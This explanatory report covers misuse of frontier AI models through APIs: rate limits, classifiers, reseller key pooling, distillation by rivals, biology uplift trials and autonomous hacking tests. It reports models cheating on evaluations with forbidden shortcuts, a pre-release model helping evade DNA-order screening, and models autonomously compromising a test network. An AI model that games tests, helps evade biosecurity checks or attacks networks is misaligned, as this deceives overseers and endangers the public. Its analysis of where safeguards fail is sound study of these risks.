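# Misuse of Frontier AI Models Through Their APIs, and Copying by Rival Developers

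## How API access works and what its limits count

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, on their own servers and sell access to them. Customers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive its responses. In the countries a developer serves, almost anyone with a means of payment can open an account. Most customers write code, process documents or build products with the model. Some use it to work on pathogens and toxins, break into networks, run scams, or collect answers in bulk to train a competing model. Developers respond with identity checks, filters and rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens an account may use, or how much it may spend, in a given time. How much these limits achieve depends on what they count and whose usage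 they include.

### From key to log

A new customer opens an account, which Anthropic calls an organisation, and generates a key, a secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. The key ties each request to the account, so a thief who copies it can send requests as the customer. Each request specifies a model and contains text, often with instructions, files and earlier conversation. A request and its response make up one exchange, the unit developers usually use to report traffic.

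Models process text as tokens, each of which may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. An English word takes slightly more than one token on average. Developers charge by the token, with a higher price for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.

Classifiers screen every request to the Fable models, the strongest that Anthropic sells to the general public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect prohibited tasks and harmful outputs. They examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Requests for offensive hacking techniques, and many requests in dual-use biology (work that serves both beneficial and harmful ends), can go to a weaker model instead. No model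 answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's apps switch to the weaker model automatically, but API customers have to set this up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that customers who don't will receive an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

At first Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for these refusals in biology, copying and frontier model development to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, so probing a filter thousands of times in these areas costs money even if every attempt fails.

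A classifier that screens text has little information about the person who sent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, acknowledges this problem in advanced biology, where the same question can come from a drug developer or a weapons programme. It proposes trusted access, in which a developer gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI announced such a scheme for security researchers in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individual members go through a government ID check and, since September 2026, must log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For biologists, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable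 identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a comparable scheme for security work and has had three levels of access since October 2026.

The last step is logging. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows it to keep content flagged by its classifiers for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It keeps data from the Fable models and the related, restricted Mythos models for at least 30 days because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Certain business customers can get a temporary exemption. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers keep their content out of them. In August 2026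 it was testing a way to spot misuse across related interactions without retaining the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). These retention rules matter because nearly everything outsiders know about misuse through APIs comes from what developers found in their logs.

### Requests, tokens and money

Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out the company's current caps in full. They depend on the model and on the customer's usage tier, which Anthropic assigns automatically from the account's usage history and standing. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the standard figures are these:

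| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 |

A customer who reaches any one of these limits has to stop, so the tightest one is what matters, and it is rarely the number of requests. If a customer on the Start tier sent 4,000 requests in a minute, the output allowance would leave 25 tokens for each answer, about one sentence. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the same allowance covers 100 requests a minute. Over a month, the $500 spending limit is far tighter than the output limit. Output at full speed for 30 days would come to 4.3 billion tokens, which would stay within $500 only if a million tokens cost about 12 cents or less, far below the price of frontier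 models.

The per-minute caps work as a "token bucket". The allowance refills continuously up to a maximum, and each request draws it down, so a customer who uses it up waits seconds for more, not until the next day. The real allowance is larger than the table shows, for several reasons. Input does not count if the customer has sent it before and Anthropic's servers have stored it for reuse. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute who reuses 80% of the input can process ten million a minute. Large jobs that can wait go through a separate queue, which holds up to 200,000 requests even on the Start tier. Customers can also ask for higher limits, and those on custom contracts have no standard monthly cap.

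New accounts may start in an Evaluation tier with limits below the published figures, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Anthropic says its limits in general are meant to prevent abuse, manage capacity, share it fairly and spare customers accidental bills. But a request's subject doesn't affect how it counts toward the limits, so a question about a toxin uses no more of the allowance than a question of the same length about tax law.

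### Whose limit applies

Anthropic sets its limits per organisation, so for a customer with a direct account, all the keys and projects in the organisation share one allowance.

Many companies instead rent the same models through a cloud platform, whose limits may replace the developer's. Amazon's Bedrock service sets quotas for each Amazon account, model and region, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. It limits tokens per minute and per day, and for some Claude models it does not cap the number of requests. The default daily quota is the per-minute quota multiplied by the 1,440 minutes in a day, so it adds no further restriction, though new accounts may get lower quotas. Amazon also resells Anthropic's own platform, where Anthropic's limits apply and Amazon handles the billing.

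Consumer subscription limits reset on a different schedule. Most paid Claude plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and the more expensive plans add a weekly limit for Fable. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that subscribers who have turned on usage credits can continue past these limits at API prices until they reach a monthly spending limit, which they choose and can set to "unlimited".

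Someone who uses a stolen API key is subject to the victim's limits, and the victim pays for the usage. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A key stolen from a large company presumably gives the thief that company's large allowance and the benefit of its clean history.

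Resellers complicate the count most. A reseller, also called a proxy service or transfer station, passes on other people's requests through accounts it controls, often against the developer's terms. Some operate openly and publish where they send requests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied others that they call shadow APIs, which sell access on their own keys, do not document where requests go, and serve regions the developer has closed off. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, so the customers include many researchers with no harmful purpose. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

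Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a reseller receives each request in readable form, chooses where to send it, and can alter both the request and the answer. The customer sees very little of this. They compared 20 resellers with the official APIs and found that nine gave measurably different answers. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. These differences do not reveal which model answered. Zhang and colleagues tested that directly by comparing the characteristic patterns of each model's answers, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed the check, so someone who pays a reseller for a frontier model may be getting a weaker one.

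The developer may also be unable to tell which customer sent a request. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source programs that resellers and other intermediaries can run. None of them gave each customer a separate key with the developer by default, so many people can appear as one account. Anthropic found a single reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Resellers also open accounts by the thousand and can spread one customer's requests across them. A limit on each account therefore does not reliably limit each person's use. Some resellers also save and sell their customers' exchanges, so a buyer can obtain a model's answers without sending it a request.

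### Uplift and its baseline

The harm a model adds is usually measured by uplift, which is how much better someone does a task with the model than with the other resources they would have had. Access alone does not show that a model added any harm. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 people complete a laboratory task using a search engine and textbooks, and 30 of another 100 complete it when they also have a frontier model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

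A model's measured effect depends on the comparison group. If that group had worked with no resources and only five members had succeeded, the same model would seem to multiply success by six, though most of that gain would come from the search engine. Another group might have the search engine and an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter it without the developer's limits. If 27 of its members succeed, the frontier model adds three percentage points, which is also the most that its developer could prevent by closing the account. The baseline should also include human help, because a person with a knowledgeable colleague, or with money to hire a criminal specialist, loses less when an API refuses a request.

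Published definitions of uplift do not always compare a model with the other models an attacker could use. Anthropic's misuse report defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", broken down into speed, scale and depth. This definition is sensible for assessing AI in general, but it attributes to Claude any help an attacker could have got from another model, so it is less useful for judging what Anthropic's own restrictions can achieve.

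### Distillation from probabilities and from text

Copying does harm through what another model learns. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms of use set by the teacher's owner, which commonly forbid using outputs to build a competitor. Anthropic uses the phrase "illicit distillation" only for covert campaigns on an industrial scale, which excludes a good deal of smaller copying that its terms also forbid.

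The word has changed its meaning since Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the method in 2015. In their version the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and almost everything else close to zero. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) the student's, training minimises

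−Σ p(v) log q(v),

summed over the whole vocabulary. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a plausible mistake and "banana" is not.

An API returns text, so the student's trainer sees only the one token w that the teacher wrote, here "Canberra", and minimises −log q(w). This is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Each token gives the student less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities would. A trainer can estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this takes many more requests. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the 2015 method is not possible through today's APIs, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation.

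Many APIs once returned token probabilities, but providers have since restricted them, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also return only summaries of the reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. The full trace is especially useful for training a copy because it shows how to break a problem down. How much a copier can still obtain depends on how many requests it can make and how many good, distinct questions it has available, which the paper treats as separate budgets. Rate limits restrict only the request budget.

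### Four routes and five kinds of evidence

Misuse through APIs takes four main forms: biological work, cyberattacks, fraud and other abuse of individuals, and copying. Each has produced a different kind of evidence, and these kinds are hard to compare.

In biology, researchers run trials in which they give a model to one group, withhold it from another and compare the results. With random assignment, a trial can show that the model caused the difference, which no other evidence here does for human users. But nobody can ethically run the real task, so volunteers work on a harmless substitute, often in small numbers and with a model that its developer has replaced by the time the results appear. For hacking, the main source is the provider's record of the accounts it banned. This record shows real people pursuing real targets, but it has no comparison group, it omits whatever the provider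 failed to detect, and outsiders can seldom inspect the logs behind it. It also doesn't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. National fraud statistics measure money lost across a whole population, to the extent that victims report it, but they rarely establish whether the swindler used a model, let alone which one.

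Traffic logs show how many exchanges a copier had with a model, but not what the student model learned from them. Interconnects calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because outputs from a poorly matched teacher can make a student worse. Researchers can partly fill this gap by training the same student with and without the teacher's answers. These experiments can establish cause as firmly as a trial, but only for the student, teacher and copying methods the researchers chose. For example, Libon and colleagues re-examined a defence that had seemed effective against a copier who trained on the raw answers. They found that tidying the collected text before training was enough to raise the student's accuracy significantly.

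Only forecasts address harms that have not happened yet, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. A forecast records what informed people believe, which is useful when a decision cannot wait, but it adds no new observations. Forecasters earn trust through their record on settled questions, and they have no record on catastrophes of this kind.

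## Trials of how much models help people with biology

The largest trial of whether models help people do laboratory biology ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them access to frontier models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that after eight weeks, four people with models and five without had completed the core workflow.

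### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the middle three form the core workflow. The virus could not cause disease, and nobody went through the process from start to finish.

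Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and pick materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or use AI. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help without the filters that ordinary customers face. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

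The completion rates were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a cut of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The main result is good evidence against a very large effect on novices but weak evidence about smaller effects.

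The intermediate results suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers used one-sided tests, which can only detect evidence that models help, and did not correct for testing several tasks. They also split the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

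Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the most useful single number from the trial, although they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, so they never showed a model what their cells looked like. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the model group became somewhat less confident in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

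The result surprised specialists. In a companion survey, experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, which evaluates AI models, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

### A larger gain on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices models from the same period and found a much larger effect. All of the tasks were done on a computer ("in silico"). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design problems, each with or without models. They had up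 to 13 hours for the hardest problems.

Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio between the two success rates. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult practical questions about work with viruses, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts scored 22.2%, working without models or colleagues and with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

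Models working alone often outscored novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research questions, the best model scored 60.5%, while novices with models averaged 42.2%. In one long virology exercise, the models gave participants no advantage, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to having provided everyone with the key scientific paper at the start.

They also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. That is worrying, but the figure is based on what participants happened to write in their responses, not on a count of how many dangerous requests the models refused. It also concerns models from mid-2025.

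Chance alone probably does not explain the gap between the two studies, because the top of Active Site's range for a typical task, 2.62, is below the gain that Zhang and colleagues measured. Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap. A question-answering task is finished once the model has written the answer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out, and one mistake can undo days of correct work. Suppose a model raises the share of novices with a sound plan from 20% to 60%, and one in ten of those with a sound plan can execute it. Completion then triples from 2% to 6%, but in two groups of 76 that would mean about two people against five, a difference too small for the trial to detect reliably.

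Novices on the computer tasks also had less to work out, because an expert had already written each question in the technical terms that get a good answer from a model. In the lab, a novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it, and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference as one explanation for the gap between their results and the models' test scores.

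The starting points also differed. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect assistant could not have raised the success rate on that task by more than a factor of 1.8. Novices who score 5% have far more room to improve. The two studies are therefore compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that uplift may be substantially larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

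### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models in the Active Site trial had often given participants wrong advice. The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the US research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They wanted to check the conclusion many readers had drawn from the trial, that the need for hands-on skill protects the public from untrained attackers.

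They concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This is a purely computational problem, where one would expect a model to help most. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to make the correct product, which made the bench work look like the obstacle.

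But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 people therefore had any chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did.

That figure is best read as an upper estimate. People who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful workers, so the others might not have done as well with one. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, so bad advice may have halved the number of successes on this task. Even so, more than half of the people with a workable plan failed in the laboratory.

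Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. A repeat of the trial could well show more uplift, but how much more is unknown, because bad advice was only one of the reasons novices failed.

The broader dispute is about "tacit knowledge", know-how that is hard to write down or teach. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions can take years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest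 route to misuse requires only the easier skills, which a great many people already have. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

Active Site's results give this argument some support. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet over half of the internet group managed it alone. But the trial also counts against the argument, because graduates learn with teachers beside them, and about 94% of the novices, who had no teachers, failed to complete the core workflow despite up to 156 hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. The argument depends on how much expert judgement a dangerous outcome requires, and nobody can publish detailed evidence on that without helping an attacker.

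The sources on this side of the argument also overlap. Nelly Mak is an author of both the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge, and several SecureBio researchers worked on the computer-based study. The reanalysis does weaken the inference that novices failed in 2025 because they lacked manual skill, but it doesn't show how far they would get with good advice.

### Biologists with doctorates

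Early trials found that models gave trained people little measurable help. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain compared with using the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. Both trials used models that are now several generations old.

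Anthropic reports a clearer gain in its system card (a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from 2026. The company gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence work, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

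The 12 people who used Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards averaged 4.3 critical failures. Their protocols were significantly better than those of the six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one contained two critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable. It adds that even with a perfect document, there would be a significant gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out, since this work is difficult even for experts.

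These groups are very small, so their averages can vary a lot. Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, though the older model is unlikely to have been better. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in their 16 hours and the later groups had three, which may explain some of the difference. Mythos Preview working without a human averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the people seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

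Anthropic also asked ten PhD-level biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. All ten biologists had access to the model, so the exercise did not measure how much better they did with it than they would have done without it.

More than a dozen specialists then tested the model themselves. The median uplift score was two out of four, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it the top score, though two biologists compared using it to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Several said it helped most with subjects they knew little about, although one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. The model tended to over-complicate plans, and it elaborated on bad ideas instead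 of challenging them. Anthropic measures uplift in these assessments against the tools available in 2023, so the scores overstate what the newest model adds for someone who already has last year's model.

### Tests of the newest models

The models have improved since these trials, and most of the evidence on the newest ones comes from tests without human participants. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's flagship model, released on 17 November. An early version with the biology classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Experts scored 21.6%. The early version also improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio calls the changes mixed, with no distinct step up in ability. The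 scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge, not the help a customer would get.

The more consequential finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's test of whether models will help users evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request even with the classifiers off. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them all along. The model's own refusals matter because a user might get around the classifiers, and because developers switch the classifiers off for some customers with trusted access.

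High scores on such tests are weaker evidence about laboratory work than they seem. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities in early 2025, and it was among the models that the Active Site participants used a few months later. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested models on a task closer to daily research. They gave models the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects up to a decision point and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, but the criteria reflected what the laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks.

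The models tested in LabBench interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. In November, OpenAI released its own test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. OpenAI argues that tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

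Developers' judgements about the newest models rely on fairly few people. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Outside reviewers reached the same conclusion about the next version in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, where CB stands for chemical and biological. But they objected that the decision depended on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of these risks. They also estimated that human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model on one automated design task, so the model's score may understate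 what it can do.

### Whether novices are the wrong people to study

Some critics of the Active Site trial think it should have studied experts rather than novices. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial detects uplift in novices, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Two past cases give this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had trained scientists in its weapons programme, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

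The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. In a hypothetical country of 300 million people, 200,000 have doctorates in biology, and one person in a million would kill on a large scale if able to. That makes about 300 such people in the general public and 0.2 among the biologists. With these numbers, novices are the larger threat if their chance of success is more than 1/1,500 of a biologist's. A small increase in novices' chance of success could then matter a great deal. But for the most demanding projects that chance may be effectively zero, in which case having more novices adds little to the threat.

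The evidence on who gains more is thin. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, experts improved their accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and students by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Active Site found no sign that previous biology experience changed how much models helped people grow cells, but all its participants were close to beginners. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, specialists in the relevant field already have the basic competence, so they mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while people from neighbouring fields can use a model to fill a gap in their knowledge. This fits what Anthropic's specialists said, and it suggests that people with some relevant training and a few specific gaps are the group most worth studying.

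The objection is sound against using the trial as a general test of whether a model is safe to release, but it is not a reason to ignore novices. The METR author accepts that the trial directly addressed only one threat, an untrained person who wants to do laboratory work, but argues that it holds lessons for other threats.

### What no trial has measured

No published trial has measured how much models help experts in a laboratory. The trials of trained biologists tested only written plans, and the large laboratory trial used novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* offers indirect evidence. It describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory work. However, the report concerns lawful research, and a survey of working scientists cannot replace a trial with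 a comparison group.

An expert trial would be hard to run. Experts are scarce and differ widely in experience, so two randomly chosen groups might not match. Instead, each expert could do comparable tasks with and without a model, in random order, and the trial would compare each person's two sets of results. Success is also harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work could be dangerous.

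No trial has followed people through a whole project. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to obtain. It paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and allowed them no outside help. Someone with a strong motive might persist for much longer than the study's eight weeks, or recruit a colleague with the missing skills.

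Another obstacle is how long trials take. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared while it was running. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the results of quicker tests. This would work for models behind an API, because their developers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

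The trials also do not measure how much of the help a developer could prevent by closing an account, because no comparison group had a capable open-weight model. Participants without the tested model had the internet or, in Anthropic's trial, one of its earlier models.

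## Controlled tests of hacking and deception

Tests of hacking and deception can come much closer to the harmful act than the biology trials did. No ethics board would let volunteers make a dangerous virus, but researchers can build an imitation company on their own servers and let a model break into it. Phishing emails try to trick readers into clicking a malicious link, and researchers can send volunteers a harmless version and count the clicks.

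### Single challenges

The simplest hacking test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained puzzle in which a model must exploit a security flaw to reach a hidden string of text. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses 95 of them at four difficulty levels, according to the news site The Decoder. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later, the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% soon afterwards.

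Some tests of this kind are now too easy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the 39.0% score is the better guide to how the model would perform on flaws that were not in its training data.

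Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI on a more realistic test, in which the model gets a goal and current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that let it run commands on servers with a widely used database system. Another was in a browser, but the testers had disabled one of the browser's protective layers, so the flaw alone would not have allowed a full attack under ordinary settings. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

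Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. Britain's safety institute checked five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, and all five sometimes tried shortcuts, some of them explicitly forbidden, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Attacks on a whole network

A real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts from hours to weeks. To test whether a model can carry one out, researchers build a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. The institute later tested a newer version of the model, which completed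 The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced a set of ranges that any researcher can use and described frontier systems as "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

Within six months, that description no longer fitted the best models, at least on a test network. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder range, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, gave it stronger security controls and did not plant a way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Each model started with a network connection but no password, and had to gain administrative control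 of the research division's Windows systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

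Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on this network, at 95% confidence. But all 12 attempts were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many other networks the model could take over. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. That makes the result less impressive as a test against a hardened design, though real networks contain mistakes too, and finding them is a large part of an attacker's work.

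The institute has not yet published Zero Energy results for other developers' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks.

### What the test network lacked

Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team to watch for intruders or respond to alarms, which is probably its most important difference from a well-run company. An attacker who never makes a technical mistake would finish every time on a range without defenders. If an attack takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each one, the same attacker would finish only 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32).

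Real defenders vary a great deal. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attacked a water facility and a government organisation and got into both. The water facility quickly isolated them, but the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A test range without defenders may be a fair approximation of an organisation that ignores its alerts.

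Irregular's results suggest that stealth has improved less than other skills. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 52% on the evasion tasks, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, but did better than Sol in the other two areas tested. The whole set had only 22 tasks, so the comparison is weak.

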